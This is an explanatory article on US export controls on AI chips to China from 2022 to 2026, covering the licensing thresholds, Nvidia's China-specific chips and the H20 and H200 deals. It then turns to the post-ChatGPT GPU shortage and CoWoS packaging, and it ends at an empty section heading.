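# US export controls on AI chips and the global GPU shortage

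## What are AI chips, and how does an export control stop their sale?

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government license before selling China the most powerful processors used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first of these rules on October 7, 2022 and has revised them several times since. Less than eight weeks after the first rule, the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT, and demand for the same processors soon exceeded what the industry could make. Buyers outside China also faced high prices and long waits, and a new shortage began in 2026.

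### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The central processor of an ordinary computer works through varied instructions a few at a time, while a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. The American company Nvidia introduced the GPU in 1999 for computer games, where every point on the screen needs much the same calculation. GPUs also suit neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, because the work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize objects in photographs. After its success Nvidia moved investment toward AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

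The GPUs in data centers have since become different from those in gaming computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts a processor as an AI chip if it has circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers, can work with shorter, less exact numbers that take less time to process, and has memory fast enough to keep those circuits supplied with data. That memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside the processor.

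A model begins as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. In training, a computer feeds the model text or images, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous amount of data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called training compute. Pilz and colleagues found that training compute for the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

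Training a very large AI model takes many chips because one chip would be far too slow. In March 2025 the largest known AI computer was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips and a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. Training a very large model at that time took roughly 10²⁶ operations. One chip at peak speed would need roughly 3,200 years to do this. All of Colossus would need six days at peak speed, but a few weeks in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

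Much of that waiting occurs because each chip holds only part of the model or the data and must constantly exchange results with the others. The links between chips therefore matter almost as much as the chips. In the Blackwell design that Nvidia launched in 2024, 72 GPUs and 36 central processors form a single liquid-cooled unit, and a large data center holds many such units. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware of Colossus cost $7 billion and that it used 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households.

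Running a finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the chips only compute an answer to each request. Running a single copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that inference across all users generally costs many times as much as training. A country short of chips can therefore run some copies of a good model without much trouble, but it will find it harder to train a model at the frontier (the highest capability available at the time) or to serve one to hundreds of millions of people.

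### From a design to a data center

Nvidia designs its chips in California. It held more than 90% of the market for data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and Nvidia (2026) reported that its data-center business brought in $62.3 billion of its $68.1 billion revenue in the quarter to January 2026. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the chips by etching many copies of a design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of this class, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. To draw the finest patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet light machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

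Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a common base in a packaging process it calls CoWoS. Other specialist firms also package and test chips. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the parts on boards and build the boards into racks. The racks typically go to data centers owned by large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies use some of the chips themselves and rent out the rest, so an AI developer may never own a chip.

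Because of this arrangement, the company that buys a chip from Nvidia is often not the one that will use it. Nvidia sells to distributors and server makers as well as to final users. In its *Segment Information* for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Anyone trying to keep chips out of a country has to track them through several companies. A chip can also be made and delivered to a foreign data center without entering the United States, which raises the question of how a US agency can forbid its sale.

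### How a US export control works

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. A sale needs a license only if US jurisdiction covers the item and the regulations require a license to send that item to that destination or buyer, or for that use. Many goods under US jurisdiction ship without a license.

The main instrument is the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive goods that describes each by its technical properties. In its October rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. Without the second entry, an exporter could have shipped the same chip inside a server. Whether a chip was covered depended on both its arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanged data with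 other chips. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler, the official in charge of export administration at BIS, told companies that the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI. The briefing also explains how officials would treat applications.

Exporting a listed chip to China requires a license, and BIS reviews most such applications under a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. For most sellers, the rule therefore works like a ban. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year. The government can also loosen or tighten the control by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the list. In January 2026, according to ABC News, BIS allowed case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, subject to conditions on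 security and supply. The government can also impose a license requirement by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which is faster than publishing a rule. Nvidia and its American rival AMD both disclosed such letters some weeks before the October rule.

The Entity List names organizations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of it. Selling to them requires a license that sales to other buyers may not. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, adds organizations by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. The October 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek and several national supercomputing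 centers.

Neither list would accomplish much if US jurisdiction covered only American goods. The foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods based on how they were made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by saying that manufacturers outside the United States use US technology to make many supercomputer parts, and that ordinary controls would not cover those parts. The BIS *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* defines a "direct product" as the immediate product of using a technology or piece of software.

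Suppose a firm in Taiwan wants to send a TSMC-made GPU to Beijing. The chip falls under US jurisdiction if it is on the control list and meets either of two conditions on its origin. It may be the direct product of specified technology or software under US control, such as American chip-design software. Or it may come from a plant in which a major component, such as an essential machine, is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American-designed machines, so in practice any leading-edge chip meets the origin test, whoever designed it. In 2022 the rule applied only if the seller also knew that the chip was going to China, or into a computer going there. The current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, covers listed chips bound for anywhere in the world. Once the chip is under US jurisdiction, the ordinary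 license requirement for China applies, and the Taiwanese firm needs permission from the US government.

A parallel version of the rule covers organizations on the Entity List. It has mattered most for Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. In October 2023 BIS added two such designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all, to the list. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a foundry (a contract chip factory) then needed a US license to send them chips it had made to their designs.

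These controls depend largely on what a seller knows, and a seller can be careless or deceived. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) issued a rule in January 2025 on the checks that foundries and packaging firms must carry out. These firms must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS also inspects buyers abroad, and it can add a buyer to the Entity List if a foreign government blocks an inspection for long enough.

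A company can use a chip without possessing it by renting access to it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a license requirement for chips going to any data center, anywhere, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent buyers from getting around the limits on shipment by renting from third countries.

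### What the government said it wanted

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave primarily military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and improve calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also gave a human-rights reason, the use of AI to track and surveil citizens. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), repeats these reasons and notes China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

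BIS thought a narrower rule that blocked sales only to the Chinese military would fail. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, and BIS argued that this makes it hard for an exporter to tell what a product is really for. Kendler also gave a broader reason. Citing the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, she said the United States could no longer settle for a relative advantage in technologies such as advanced chips and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

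Leaks undermine the military aim of the controls more than the aim of keeping a lead in AI. A weapons laboratory can do a good deal with a few thousand chips, and it is hard to stop that few from getting through. A lead in AI depends on how much computing power a whole industry can gather over years, so a control that leaks could still help preserve it. This second aim has become the more prominent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole series of rules as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies need for frontier AI models, civilian as well as military.

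### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

An AI system also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to restrict any of these. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for restricting chips instead. An algorithm is easy to copy and cannot be withdrawn once someone has published it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption method RSA. A chip is a physical object that does one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and compare their specifications, which is hard to do with talent. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they draw so much power. So few companies control the critical steps of chip production that a government with influence over a handful of them can affect the world's supply.

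That last point is the most likely to weaken. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists better algorithms, better hardware and the incentive to evade or decouple among the limits of governing AI through computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that countries could eventually build their own chip industries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that AI might come to need a different type of computing hardware. Chip controls give a government leverage only while the chips are necessary and hard to make elsewhere, and the controls give China a reason to try to make its own chips and to reduce its need for them.

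Concentration also affects every other buyer. The barriers that keep new firms out of the industry also keep existing ones from expanding quickly, so when orders surge, selling a chip to one customer means another has to wait. Kendler said in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that BIS had drawn its rule narrowly to avoid disrupting global supply chains. In December 2026 ABC News reported that manufacturing, packaging and memory were still struggling to keep pace with demand. The chips that China cannot buy may go to the next customer in line. Or buyers who fear the next rule may order early and hoard, which would make the wait longer.

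## Which chips did each version of the US rules block?

The first restrictions came as private letters. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China or Russia its A100, on sale since 2020, or its successor, the H100, which was about to ship. The letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia disclosed the letter to investors five days later and warned that about $400 million of that quarter's expected sales to China were at risk. AMD received a similar letter that blocked exports of its MI250.

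### The 2022 limits and the chips built to pass them

The October 2022 rule expressed that comparison with the A100 as two numerical limits, and a chip needed a license for China if it reached both. The first was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic speed. The second, as the law firm Covington explained at the time, was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for the data a chip can exchange with other chips, counting traffic in both directions but excluding traffic to ordinary memory. The chip limits took effect on October 21.

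BIS later named the arithmetic score total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write it as

TPP = 2 × MAC × b

where MAC is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Put more simply, TPP is trillions of operations per second times bit length. Multiplying by the bit length lets officials compare chips that advertise their speed in different ways, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which come to 4,800.

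The same rule defined a chip's speed as the highest the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, with every part of the chip working at once. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest score applies. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some of the work when half the numbers in a table are zeros, and Nvidia often advertises the resulting doubled speed. BIS counts only the speed without this shortcut.

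The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit. Its links run at 600 GB/s, exactly the limit.

A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could make a version that didn't need one by lowering either number, and it chose to lower the link speed. The A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's full arithmetic speed for AI work but links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon in both as basically identical to that of the restricted chips. Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, which matter for physical simulation but hardly at all for AI.

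Slower links matter most when many chips train one model together. For a job that fits on one chip, an H800 was about as good as an H100. In multi-chip training, programmers can recover some of the lost speed by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s.

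Anyone could check the chip limits against a data sheet, but even a chip below them could need a license if the seller knew it was going into a Chinese supercomputer. Under the definition Covington quotes, a supercomputer is a system capable of 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 65 feet square and 10 feet high.

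### October 2023: no more credit for slow links

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned of other chips offering "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it controlled. The new rule no longer considered link speed, the National Law Review noted, so any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a license. That ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied to its data-center chips immediately.

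A limit on TPP alone would have left another way around the rules. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a chip area of 814 square millimeters. A designer could split it into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of just under 4,000, and a buyer could order four times as many. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Splitting a chip lowers the TPP of each piece but not its density, so each quarter of an H100 would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19.

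The rule puts data-center chips into two bands. The upper band contains any chip with

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The lower band contains any chip with

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

License applications to export upper-band data-center chips to China face a presumption of denial. For a lower-band chip, the exporter can instead notify BIS and wait 25 days, during which officials may object. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each quarter would fall in the upper band because of its performance density. Cutting it into ten would produce chips with a TPP of about 1,580, which is under every limit, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips and would lose much of their speed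 in the connections.

BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers unless their TPP reached 4,800. The exemption was meant for gaming cards, but it narrowly excluded Nvidia's best one, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

The 2023 rule also required exporters to get a license for some forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though BIS would generally approve sales to buyers there. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. BIS had read reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China.

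BIS was still interested in the links between chips, and asked the industry whether chips could be built so that they would not work in very large groups. It offered to exempt such chips if so. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely with each other but exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the set. A buyer could train small and medium models on such a set, but joining many sets to train a frontier model would be impractical.

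### Six chips under three rules

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, each just below one of the limits. The L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, below the 1,600 at which any control begins. The L20's TPP is over 1,600, but its density is 3.14, below the limit of 3.2. The H20, the most important of the three, has the same size of silicon as the H100 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. Its TPP is 2,368, below the limit of 2,400.

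The table covers the main chips, with figures for the versions that go into Nvidia's large servers. The calculations use 16-bit speeds. "Blocked" means the chip needed a license that BIS presumed it would refuse. The last column applies the January 2026 rule described below.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | TPP per mm² | Memory (GB/s) | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
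| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Blocked: reaches both limits | Blocked: TPP over 4,800 | Case by case: under both ceilings |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Legal: links under 600 | Blocked: TPP over 4,800 | Under both ceilings, but built for China |
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Blocked: reaches both limits | Blocked: TPP over 4,800 | Case by case: under both ceilings |
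| H800 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Legal: links under 600 | Blocked: TPP over 4,800 | Under both ceilings, but built for China |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Legal: TPP under 4,800 | Legal: TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 | Under the list's limits; license required by letter since April 2025 |
| H200 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Blocked: reaches both limits | Blocked: TPP over 4,800 | Case by case: under both ceilings |

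Nvidia met the 2022 rule with the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had slower links between chips. It met the 2023 rule with the H20, which had lower computing speed but kept the full-speed links. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, and the rules did not yet limit memory speed.

That combination makes the H20 poor at training but good at running finished models. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and with 16-bit weights it performs about one operation per byte for each user it is serving. The H20 can do 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and the H100 can do 295. If a chip is answering only a few users at a time, both spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the H20 is about a fifth faster because its memory is. Once it is answering more than about 37 at a time, the H20 runs short of arithmetic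 and the H100 pulls ahead. (This leaves out the memory traffic for each user's own conversation, which favors the H20 further.)

### Controls on memory, and a rule for the whole world

Until December 2024, the limits applied to processors and the computers that contain them. A Chinese company that designed its own processor could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for it from South Korea. That month, BIS added HBM with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimeter of the memory package to the control list. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this generally seems to allow exports of HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but restrict HBM2e and everything newer.

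The memory limit applies only to HBM sold separately. When the memory is packaged with a processor, officials assess the processor instead. The H20 carries 96 gigabytes of HBM3, a newer standard than HBM2e, and remained legal to sell to China after December 2024. A Chinese company could therefore buy restricted memory as part of an American chip, but not separately for use with its own chip.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the 2023 limits on chips but applied them worldwide. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Israel, each got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s.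 Data-center companies that met security standards could apply for more. The rule also placed the first export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The quotas never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration objected to the burden on companies and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026. The October 2023 chip limits did not depend on the rule and stayed in force throughout.

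### The H20: stopped in April 2025, released that summer

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia, again by letter, that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The H20 was still under every published limit, but the government was now restricting it for how fast it could read its memory, the property that made it useful for running models. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it had made or ordered and could no longer sell. AMD received a similar letter about its MI308.

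The stop lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses. The terms became public in August. The government expected 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD would pay the same share on the MI308. This arrangement was new in US export control, and its legal basis was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation codifying the arrangement.

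By then the Chinese government was the obstacle to H20 sales. On July 31 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including the possibility of remote shutdown, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. It sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter in which the halt to sales began.

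### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% payment to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The newer Blackwell chips remained blocked. ABC News reported that Trump called the payment a tariff.

The H200 is a much bigger concession than the H20. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

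The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP of less than 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB/s, and it was commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.
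- There is enough supply in the United States. The exporter must certify that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a US customer, for use in the United States, for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- Production for China will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
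- The total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the first US shipment to the date of the application.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no military user or organization on the Entity List will get remote access to them.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no stake in the deal, tests every shipment there before it leaves. It may test a sample from each batch.

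The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and name any remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia or six other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

The performance ceiling allows both chips Trump had named. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 at a TPP of 15,832 with 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and AMD's MI325X at a TPP of 20,800 with 6,000 GB/s. The MI325X is 1% below the TPP limit.

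The limit on volume is looser than it may sound because it is cumulative. Nvidia could sell China half as many H200s as it had sold in the United States since the chip's launch in 2024, so a million US sales would allow half a million sales to China. The limit also works against chips designed for China. The H800 is well under the performance ceiling, but Nvidia built it for Chinese buyers and sold almost none in the United States, so it could sell almost none to China under this rule. For the first time since 2022, the rules gave Nvidia a reason to sell China the same chip it sold at home.

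According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), only exports from the United States get the case-by-case review, and shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to qualify for the review, a chip bound for China has to enter the United States, go through the laboratory and leave again. When it enters, it is subject to a new 25% tariff, which covers chips with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The government collects its share through this import duty, which avoids at least the most obvious objection to the H20 deal, the ban on taxing exports.

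Oddly, the rule is stricter on Chinese companies' data centers abroad than on those in China. A Chinese cloud company that applies for H200s for a site in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but it faces a presumption of denial if the site is in Malaysia.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how far the change narrowed the gap between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States and the best one that could legally go to China. When the H20 was the best legal chip, the American B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. The H200 lowers that ratio to 3.54 and gives Chinese buyers about twice as much TPP per dollar as the H20. They also found a ratio of 3.54 for the 2022 rules, since the H800 has the same TPP as the H200. But the H800 had less than half the H200's link speed and about 30% less memory bandwidth, so a Chinese company with a license for H200s gets a better chip than any it could buy legally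 in 2023.

These ratios overstate the gap for training. TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest score, and the B300 gets its score from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not support. Developers still do most training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and at 16 bits the B300 is a little over twice as fast as the H200.

### What Nvidia sold, and why it stopped

US approval did not lead quickly to sales. On the day BIS posted the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) quoted David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. The fullest account of what followed is a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Beijing then restricted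 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Several of the large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. In early November 2026, around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland.

If that number is right, the chips have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, twelve times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India over three years. Under the 50% limit, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers before it could send that many. The number is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, which would pay for only 80,000 H200s at a plausible price of $30,000 each. Nvidia must have either recorded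 most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in earlier quarters or not yet counted it as sold. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already cleared the American controls, and China's own government kept them from Chinese data centers.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China and that its forecast assumed no further sales. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to the US government's new rule on remote access to chips, issued the day before, and to the departure a week earlier of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales. Huang returned as chief executive before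 the end of the month. Beijing's restrictions alone could explain the halt, since Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of chips stuck in Hong Kong and little reason to send more. The January 2026 rule makes H200 sales possible but does not require Nvidia to sell the chips or China to let them in.

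## Why were there not enough GPUs?

In 2023, even customers not restricted by export rules could not get enough AI chips. An earlier GPU shortage had ended only months before, but it involved different products and had different causes.

### Gaming cards, 2020 to 2022

The earlier shortage was of graphics cards for home computers. During the pandemic, many people bought computers and games consoles, and the gaming cards that Nvidia launched in September 2020 sold out at once. Cryptocurrency miners wanted the same cards because the Ethereum network paid people whose computers were first to solve numerical puzzles, and GPUs did this best. When Ethereum's price soared in early 2021, miners bought cards in bulk and resellers charged far more than the list price. That February, Nvidia began selling cards designed to mine Ethereum at about half speed, so that more would go to gamers.

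Demand then collapsed as pandemic buying faded and, in September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Much of the electronics industry went through a similar cycle. The consultancy Prismark, cited by the trade site 3D InCites, found that demand heated up in late 2020 and that almost every part of the supply chain had gone into a major correction by the end of 2022.

The surplus of gaming cards did little to help AI developers. Samsung made the processors for Nvidia's 2020 gaming cards, which used an ordinary type of memory that sat beside the processor on a circuit board. TSMC made the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. Idle capacity for gaming cards could not produce that memory or packaging.

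### The rush for H100s

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, just as the H100 was reaching customers. The computing power used to train notable AI models had already been growing for years, at a rate Pilz and colleagues measured as fourfold a year, or sixteenfold every two years. The H100 came a little over two years after the A100 and trained models about 2.3 times as fast, according to Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a market survey that draws on conversations with cloud executives and AI founders. The remaining sevenfold increase had to come mostly from using more chips or running them for longer.

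ChatGPT added to the shortage because OpenAI needed GPUs to answer its users and many other companies now wanted to train a rival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was so short of GPUs that "the less people use our products the better". Pascal reports that OpenAI lacked capacity both for running models and for training them, and that Altman would have chosen more for running them over more for training them.

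The clusters developers wanted were growing fast. Training Falcon-40B, an openly released model, took 384 A100s. The startup Inflection used 3,500 H100s for a model comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December 2023. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 ranged from 10,000 to 25,000 A100s. Elon Musk guessed that GPT-5 might need 30,000 to 50,000 H100s.

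In August 2023 Pascal tried to add up how many H100s companies wanted:

- 50,000 for OpenAI
- 22,000 for Inflection
- 30,000 each for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle
- 100,000 for CoreWeave, Lambda and other neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs
- 10,000 each for four smaller AI companies, including Anthropic
- between 25,000 and 100,000 for Meta

With the higher figure for Meta, the total is 432,000 chips, worth about $15 billion at $35,000 each. Nvidia's total data-center revenue was $4.28 billion in the quarter to April 2023. Pascal called the numbers guesses and warned of double counting, since some of Microsoft's 30,000 might be chips it meant to rent to a startup also on the list. But even half the total would be nearly two quarters of Nvidia's data-center sales at that rate, and the list left out Chinese companies, which wanted large numbers of H800s.

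Cloud companies were the main buyers. In *Chatbot frenzy driving HBM demand, CoWoS shortage*, Clarke (2023) reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Baidu and ByteDance all invested heavily in AI servers that year. Pascal estimated that Google's cloud had about 25,000 H100s and Microsoft's between 10,000 and 40,000, most of them for OpenAI. CoreWeave, a far smaller company, had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000.

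CoreWeave could get so many GPUs because Nvidia rationed its chips. Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, and gave each customer an allocation. Pascal's contacts thought Nvidia favored promising startups and cloud companies that, unlike Google and Amazon, were not designing competing chips. This was partly speculation, but it fits CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested.

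Few buyers wanted a chip other than the H100. One researcher told Pascal that it was up to three times as efficient as the A100 for 1.5 to 2 times the price. AMD's chips were an option in theory, but most AI software ran on Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and a startup that spent months adapting its code might reach the market after its competitors. AMD's newest AI chips also used HBM and CoWoS, so buyers who switched to them would still have had to wait for the same limited supply.

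### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC uses it because HBM needs so many wires. Each stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 lines at once, so a chip with five or six stacks needs several thousand very short connections. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires that are fine enough and close enough together, so TSMC puts a thin piece of silicon, called an interposer, under the chips and prints the wires on it with chipmaking machines.

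For an H100, the work goes roughly like this:

1. TSMC makes the GPUs on one wafer, tests them and cuts them apart.
2. On another wafer, it makes the interposers. These have fine wiring on top and metal-filled holes that carry power and signals down through the silicon. They contain no transistors and do no computing.
3. It sets a GPU and its HBM stacks side by side on each interposer and joins them to it with thousands of microscopic solder bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" step.
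4. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the metal in the holes shows, and adds larger solder bumps there.
5. It cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each on a substrate, a small board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board.

A fault in the last steps is expensive because it can ruin a working GPU and several good memory stacks. Interposers also take up a lot of silicon, since each must hold the memory as well as the processor. A wafer fits about 60 processors the size of the H100's but only about half as many interposers, so each wafer of GPUs can need up to two wafers of interposers.

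### Why packaging ran out before wafers

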